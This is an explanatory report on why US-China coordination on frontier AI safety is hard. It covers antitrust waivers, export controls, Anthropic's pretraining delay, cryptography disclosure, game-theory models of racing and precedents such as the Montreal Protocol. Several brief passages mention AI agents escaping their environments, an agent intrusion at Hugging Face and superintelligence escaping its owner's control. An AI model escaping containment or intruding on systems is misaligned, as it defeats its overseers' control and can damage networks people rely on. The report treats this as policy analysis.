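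A waiver from the antitrust agencies would only partly protect the companies, because private customers can also sue. Full protection would require an act of Congress. A 2015 law provides a precedent. It protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats, though it did not allow them to agree on how fast to work.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. The administration has been hostile to the request, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations and easier to attack.

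#### Export and security rules

American export rules restrict the transfer of controlled technology to foreigners, even in a private conversation inside the United States. Published research is generally exempt, so an Anthropic engineer can discuss a published paper with a counterpart at Moonshot AI, but may need a licence to explain unpublished methods that the rules control. Information about nuclear weapons, and some about biological ones, may also be classified, so the engineers who most need to compare dangerous test results are the least free to do so.

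Companies add restrictions of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic barred businesses anywhere in the world from using its models if they were majority-owned by companies headquartered in China or other restricted regions. Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation at the Geneva talks a year and a half earlier, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that no other frontier developer had gone that far (Chhabra 2025). No law required the ban, so Anthropic could relax it for safety research.

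### Slowing down

The idea of a slowdown had support inside the companies before their leaders took it up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown but did not call for one to begin yet. The signatories argued that every company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

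Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also thought the Hugging Face intrusion could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

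Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause were premature. The models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous model would behave, so researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

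The White House responded with a milder measure, a voluntary accord announced on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company as attending the meeting and reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord could improve safety inside each company, but it did not slow any of them down.

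#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped training twice by late September because its agents had escaped.

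At the same time, Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

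In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
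| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, the time gained is only about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay, probably mainly because Anthropic postponed one stage of the work while its research continued. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing ideas on smaller models and improving the training method, so the January run should start from a better design and make up much of the lost time. A waiting period gains more time because it temporarily keeps each new model, the best AI researcher, out of the work.

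Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His remark is consistent with Lifland's estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive, because he was describing how much the delay could hurt Anthropic, and a delay that hurts one company can change very little for everyone else.

#### Why rivals set the limit

A complete halt by one company would not solve the problem either, because it can delay frontier development by at most that company's lead over the next developer. If the leading developer is two months ahead and stops everything for six months, the second developer reaches the same point after two months, and the other four months add no further delay.

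The same reasoning applies to countries. If all the American developers paused together, their lead over China would limit how long the pause could last. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's average of seven months is at the lower end of that range. A joint American pause might therefore gain half a year. That is much better than three days, and could be enough to fix known problems in security and testing. Lifland believes that making very capable AI safe will take many years of slowdown, and so concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

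#### Anthropic's conditions on China

Amodei thinks a global slowdown would need cooperation with China, but he attaches conditions to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants the United States to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. In his September essay, he also emphasises how hard it is to verify that other countries comply.

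An earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause had similar conditions. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as a collective suspension that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped at the same time and others could check that they had. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part, a condition no developer can meet by itself.

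#### What a joint pause would need

The companies would need legal permission, probably from Congress, and the participation of every developer close enough to overtake the others. They would also have to agree on which work to stop. A ban on large training runs would leave them free to keep improving existing models, much as Anthropic's researchers can during its delay. A ban on all research that makes models more capable would achieve more, but that research is harder to separate from safety research, which often uses the same experiments.

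Amodei's proposals would let the government block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Lifland supports that power but prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is still so poor that every decision to block a model would be a contested judgement. A compute limit avoids that judgement but slows useful research as well as dangerous research.

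Outside evaluators working inside each company could report whether it had really paused. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, but Chinese developers would have to accept comparable scrutiny before a pause could cover both countries. The participants would also need to agree in advance on when to restart, since a pause with no end date would give each a reason to prepare secretly for its collapse.

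Some critics think all of this is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström wants to stop the car, and Lifland would also start with a pause, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Lifland would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

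### Do these calls serve the leaders?

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Anthropic was near the top of every recent ranking when it asked the industry to slow down, and it went public less than two weeks before the November essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that a company winning the race should help decide how to run it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration made the same charge with the phrase "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want a barrier to keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs,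 Antitrust Shield*.

Critics can also cite Anthropic's position on open-weight models. The Internet Governance Project (2026) notes that the company did not sign an open letter in July in which more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged Washington not to restrict such models. Free models are one of the main threats to a business that sells access to closed ones, but it is also true that nobody can recall them once they are released.

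The unilateral delay does not fit this explanation very well, because it holds back Anthropic but not its competitors. A company that cared only about protecting its lead would have waited until the others had to stop too. The proposals that apply to everyone are more open to suspicion, because slowing all developers equally would tend to preserve their current ranking. Amodei himself promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may well believe that this is also the safest ranking, but a developer or country in second place has less reason to accept a plan designed to keep it there.

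Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun quickly responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

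Neither response denied that AI is dangerous, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. The Chinese objection was to a slowdown that came with tighter restrictions on China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants Beijing's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to compute. Amodei's essays do not give Chinese developers much of an answer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally sympathetic reading, finds that the concrete requests on China are three American bills to tighten chip controls.

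### The cryptography findings

Developers have had more success coordinating on what to disclose. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and state secrets private. People in every country depend on much the same methods, so a weakness in one method concerns everyone.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model about lattice cryptography, a family of new methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Cryptographers anywhere, including in China, could read the papers and check their own systems. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of experts, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two main American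 standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to the new methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated a second set of discoveries, about cryptography in use today, very differently and have not published them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the companies told the US government, and that American officials then urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

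The two companies answered on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Agreeing on a common position within days was a considerable achievement for two competitors. But they had a narrow subject, an obvious shared danger and a government that wanted them to cooperate, none of which applies to a general slowdown.

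It is reasonable to keep a serious flaw secret for a while, because publishing it would help attackers immediately, while banks and governments may need years to replace their systems. Software researchers usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A flaw in widely used mathematics has no single manufacturer to tell, so the developers had to choose whom to warn first.

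They chose their own government, which other countries may find worrying. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a weakness before anyone else knew of it. A Chinese developer that found the same weakness would probably tell the Chinese government first. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. If each developer tells only its own government, both governments could know of the same dangerous weakness without realizing that the other knows too.

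Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The history of cryptography supports her argument. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an important new form of encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1977.

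Her objection is stronger for cryptography than for AI development as a whole. A mathematical idea can occur to anyone with a capable model, and defenders need the research to build replacements. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so a country that agreed to stop would find it harder to continue in secret. But if only American developers paused, they would face the problem she describes, because researchers elsewhere would keep working.

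## Why is AI safety harder to coordinate than other technology issues?

A country that slows down for safety while its rival carries on may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Whether it should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, gives a rough idea of how much trust cooperation requires and how much the ability to detect cheating helps.

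### A game with two players

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below are invented and give the value of each outcome to Country A. The game is the same for Country B.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Each country would most prefer both to develop AI carefully. A country that races alone gains the lead but also runs a greater risk of an accident, so its payoff is only 3, and its careful rival's payoff is zero.

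Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Care is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice if

4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3

So if country A is only 60% sure that country B won't race, A should race, even though both countries want the same thing and neither would gain by cheating. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

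If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the probability. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help here, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does best by racing.

Much of the debate about an AI race concerns whether that payoff is closer to 3 or 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the pessimistic answer. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since safety work slows capability, any country that pauses becomes less secure, so both countries cut safety to the lowest level they can tolerate. This conclusion follows from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides.

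Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence could be disastrous even for the winner. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and show that it implies three risks. A nuclear-armed rival might attack to stop the project. A system that could defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. On these assumptions, winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. With the payoffs in their example (10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both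 race), a country would do better to hold back if it saw more than about an 11% chance that the other would too.

That reasoning influences only governments that believe it. An official who expects AI to bring ordinary military and economic gains, and considers loss of control a remote possibility, still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before restraint is in a country's own interest. In their model, racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and care brings none. They consider two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. Neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If that ratio is above about 8.9, a country would be careful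 even if its rival raced. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when losing is less painful. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold of 1.6 falls to 0.8.

The model's assumptions favor caution, since a country that "pauses" runs no risk and can still win. The model also implies that a leading country that fears catastrophe may choose to be careful, and that the country behind may treat this as its chance to overtake.

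#### Catching a cheat

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual care can last if cheats get caught. Suppose B discovers A's secret racing with probability *q* and starts racing too. A then gets 2 if caught and 5 if not, which averages 5 − 3*q*. Honest care still pays 4, so A has no reason to cheat if

5 − 3*q* ≤ 4, which means *q* ≥ 1/3

Detection can therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, at least with these numbers. A harsher penalty lowers the detection rate needed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) considers developers who earn nothing once customers learn that they ignored safety. If a cheat who was caught in this game got 0 instead of 2, a one-in-five chance of detection would be enough.

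The game leaves out a great deal. It has no false alarms, but in practice an accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could look like cheating and end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Care is also a matter of degree, and the two governments might disagree about what counts as racing. The game treats each country as a single player, but Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest, and companies have their own aims. Cooperation could be easier over repeated rounds than in a single one, but not if one side expects to win so decisively that there will be no later rounds.

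### More players and more information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level, so a winner that took half the possible precautions has a 50% chance of disaster.

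When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the overall risk is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams run 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Nobody should take these percentages literally, but they suggest that governments that fear each other less could gain a lot of safety without any treaty.

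Surprisingly, the risk of disaster with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if both learn how skilled each of them is. A team that knows it is close behind can see that a small cut in safety might win the race, so the leader has to cut safety too. Extra competitors can make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

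Information about a rival's capabilities frightens a team into cutting corners, and American and Chinese developers already have plenty of it because public rankings show how close their released models are. But the theoretical model does not make a good case for secrecy in general, since a government that wants to catch cheating needs to know how careful its rival is. Testers from the two countries could compare safety procedures without telling each other how well their unreleased models perform.

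### Five older problems

Governments have managed several other dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

| | Was the harm visible? | Were there substitutes? | How many actors mattered? | Who owned the technology? | Did cheating show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting gases | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, within years | A few large producers at first | Chemical companies | Yes, in air samples |
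| Nuclear arms | Yes, from 1945 | Hardly any | Two superpowers, later nine states | Governments | Usually, for tests and large missiles |
| Biological weapons | Seldom | Yes, for states with nuclear weapons | A handful of states | Governments, with equipment that industry also uses | No, for about two decades |
| Aviation safety | Yes, after every crash | Yes, safer designs and procedures | A few manufacturers, many airlines and regulators | Mostly companies | Usually, in audits and crash investigations |
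| Commercial cyber-theft | Partly, often years later | Yes, licences and original research | Two governments and their hackers | Governments and contractors | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Accidents yes, catastrophe no | Partly, weaker or specialised models | Two countries, a few dozen developers | Companies | Not reliably so far |

The treaty to protect the ozone layer has been a great success. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol a little over two years later. They have since phased out about 99% of the gases it covers. DuPont, the largest producer of these gases, expected to sell the replacements, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. When factories in eastern China began making a banned gas again after 2012, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to the region, and emissions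 soon fell.

Refrigerators work about as well without the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but AI's dangerous abilities have no equivalent substitute. A model that cannot find flaws in software, for example, is a worse programmer. Safer products have some room to win customers, which is the hope behind the proposal in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) that the United States lead in reliable AI instead of raw capability. That gives companies a reason to fix defects that annoy customers, but less reason to remove abilities that both customers and attackers want.

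Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can agree on limits, but not quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their strategic weapons in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, when each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Most of those cuts removed weapons that neither side needed for deterrence, and the cuts cost the civilian economy nothing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

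Biological weapons are a worrying precedent for AI. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Diplomats spent six years drafting an inspection system for the ban on these weapons, but in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose biotechnology companies' secrets. An AI developer could raise both objections to inspections today.

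Aviation is most like AI in its ownership, because private companies build the aircraft and understand them best. Countries cooperate well on aviation safety because crashes are public and one airline's safety does not disadvantage its rivals. Other countries may also bar the airlines of a country that neglects the standards. But regulators can still depend too much on a manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after American officials had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, which is a good argument for having more than one competent regulator.

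#### The 2015 promise on cyber-theft

The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is the closest precedent in one respect, because it involved the same two countries and covered activity on computers that is hard to observe. They promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary spying. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years.

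Chinese hacking began to fall before Xi made his promise, not long after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Washington was also threatening sanctions as the summit approached, and Xi was reorganising the army. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. The promise probably helped for a while, as did its narrow subject and the fact that investigators could sometimes name the culprits.

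The United States and China now trust each other less on hacking. CSIS's analysis of the Beijing summit describes Chinese state-backed hackers hidden in American energy, water and communications networks, where they could cause disruption in a future conflict. After raising cyberattacks with Xi in May 2026, Trump told reporters, "what they do, we do too." Each government already expects to find the other's hackers in systems like a power company's computers, so it could mistake an AI agent that strayed into them for a deliberate intrusion.

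### What sets AI apart

#### One model for business, science and war

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who studied technologies with both civilian and military uses. Arms control is most likely to succeed when outsiders can easily tell the two uses apart and when the technology is not spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Frontier AI meets neither condition. The same model can write a company's software, help a chemist and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to rule out the military use would also learn a good deal about its civilian uses.

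Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to single out, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. This looks doubtful in 2026, because companies use their largest data centres to train commercial models, and the next commercial model is also the next step towards superintelligence.

Governments are trying to restrain a technology they badly want. The US and China each want the best models for their rivalry with the other, and each fears what such models could do. CSIS calls this the deepest unresolved tension between the two countries. According to Arbel and Tokson, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

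#### No agreed measure of the danger

Few serious people disputed the ozone hole after 1985 because scientists had measured it, whereas AI's worst dangers are predictions. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Governments can use the same survey to argue for or against acting, because about half the researchers or more put the chance below 10%.

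In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) disagree with the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses once were. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help a negotiator decide how much economic growth to give up.

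A country's strength in AI is as hard to measure as the danger AI poses. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two countries may disagree about who is ahead. China's apparent lag behind the United States changed sharply when one well-known index switched to new questions. Negotiators who wanted to freeze the balance between the two countries would first have to agree on what it was.

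#### Private knowledge and changing products

AI negotiators have to ask companies what is possible, whereas nuclear negotiators could ask their own weapons laboratories and could order them to stop. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls the developers the world's foremost experts on their products and wants officials to consult them closely while keeping the companies' interests in mind. Consulting companies gives them a say in rules that may cost them money, but officials who left them out could easily agree to something that doesn't work.

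Singer compares testing an AI model to crash-testing a car, but explains that the comparison is imperfect. After a model is released, its developer updates it and users discover abilities that the testers missed, so a test result can become wrong even if nobody cheats. An agreement would have to specify when a changed model needs a new test, a problem that car regulators mostly avoided until recently.

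#### Copies and ideas that nobody can take back

An agreement on open-weight AI models has to work before the models are released, because published weights do not degrade and anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Under most arms agreements, governments can correct a mistake later by removing weapons, for example by dismantling missiles. Even banned gases, which stay in the atmosphere for decades, slowly break down.

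Ideas also spread, though less completely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spent longer reasoning before it answered, but said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself was the most useful clue, because it proved that the approach could work. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. They concede that some technologies spread slowly. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, because much of the skill lies in factories and their workers' experience. AI also depends on factories, for chips, but its methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

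### Talks are slower than the technology

AI can advance faster than governments negotiate. The Montreal Protocol was agreed two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, which was very fast for a treaty. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI, their officials took four months to hold a first meeting, and in November they were still building the incident channel. Over roughly the same period, AI models advanced beyond AISI's hardest cyber test.

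Forecasters expect the gap to widen. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 sharply shortened the group's estimates. The forecasters behind it all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the highest chance any of them gave of this happening before 2029 was 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

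If negotiators started work on a treaty at the Miami summit and moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did, they would finish around the beginning of 2029. According to these forecasts, the AI systems they were trying to control might already exist by then.

The forecasts could easily be wrong. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and the group wants a long slowdown, so some caution is warranted. Expert opinion has also changed a lot in a short time. Rendall and colleagues report that the median expert in a 2023 survey expected AI to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. That is a good reason to expect slower economic change, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which don't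 require manufacturing.

Speed also makes cheating harder to punish. In the game above, *q* has to be the probability of catching the cheat in time to respond. Suppose a country could build a decisive lead in six months and inspectors came once a year on a random date. Even if the inspectors never missed anything, they would have only a 50% chance of arriving in time. If the country needed only three months, the chance would be 25%, which is below the one-third that mutual care required.

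A limit that names a particular score or quantity of compute can become obsolete within a year or two, as the EU's compute threshold nearly did. A duty to report an escaped model within two days, by contrast, would make as much sense in 2029 as it does now. The governments could also agree in advance to review any technical limit every few months, though each review would give them another chance to disagree.

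### The case that AI is easier than it looks

Few actors matter at the frontier, whereas the ozone treaty eventually needed almost every country. Only two countries have developers near the frontier, and according to the UN's scientific panel they hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can count chips and large buildings that use a great deal of electricity more easily than they can count ideas.

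This is a strong argument for trying soon, because the advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware. An agreement among the few developers at the frontier would gain time on the most advanced systems, but the number of people who could do serious damage with less advanced ones would keep growing.

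The harm is also becoming more visible. In 2024 an official could dismiss the idea of an AI system breaking out of its test environment as science fiction, but by September 2026 four American companies had reported real cases. Roussel and colleagues think rising concern is already bringing a pause closer to states' self-interest. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe, and government actions such as Biden's 2023 order on safety testing. Policy has been less steady, however, as Trump cancelled Biden's order as soon as he took office. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its friends, so it is a poor guide to what Beijing fears.

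### Is there a race?

American politicians usually take the AI race for granted. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission proposed in 2024 a US programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made it a national goal, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI so that the economy would grow. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see the race as one between American companies, which use the fear of China to resist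 regulation.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, supplies much of the evidence:

- China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a crash programme would require.
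- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

There is good evidence of what Beijing had planned, but it doesn't settle how Chinese companies will behave. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and according to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Because these companies are rivals, they may be tempted to skip a month of extra testing whether or not their government is racing anyone. The same is true of companies in San Francisco, so showing that the national race is partly rhetoric removes only one of the pressures on safety.

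Arbel and Tokson also reject the idea of an AI race, arguing that there is no finish line because rivals copy each advance and no lead becomes permanent. The best objection is that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive. They doubt this because returns on research usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow everyone down. The November forecasts suggest otherwise. If the forecasters are right, there may be a finish line of some kind after all, and the cases for racing and for stopping both become stronger.

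Talk of a race can do harm whatever the answer to that question. In the trust dilemma, a country races as soon as its confidence that the other will be careful falls below two-thirds, even if the other intended to be careful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

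## Do chip controls and the contest for the lead block agreement or make it possible?

American chip controls did not stop the United States and China from talking about AI in 2026. Twelve days before the New York session, Washington accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, and it tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. But the controls have not led to any known Chinese concession on safety, because neither side seems to have offered a trade.

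### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is much longer in chips than in models. In May, analysts at CSIS put the lead in frontier models at "mere months", which fits Epoch AI's average of seven months. The lead in chips is about four years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's best chip, so Huawei will add only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

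The largest data centres differ almost as much. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then inferred from Huawei's estimated sales which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the campus had about 113,000 working chips, equal to roughly 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, had 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

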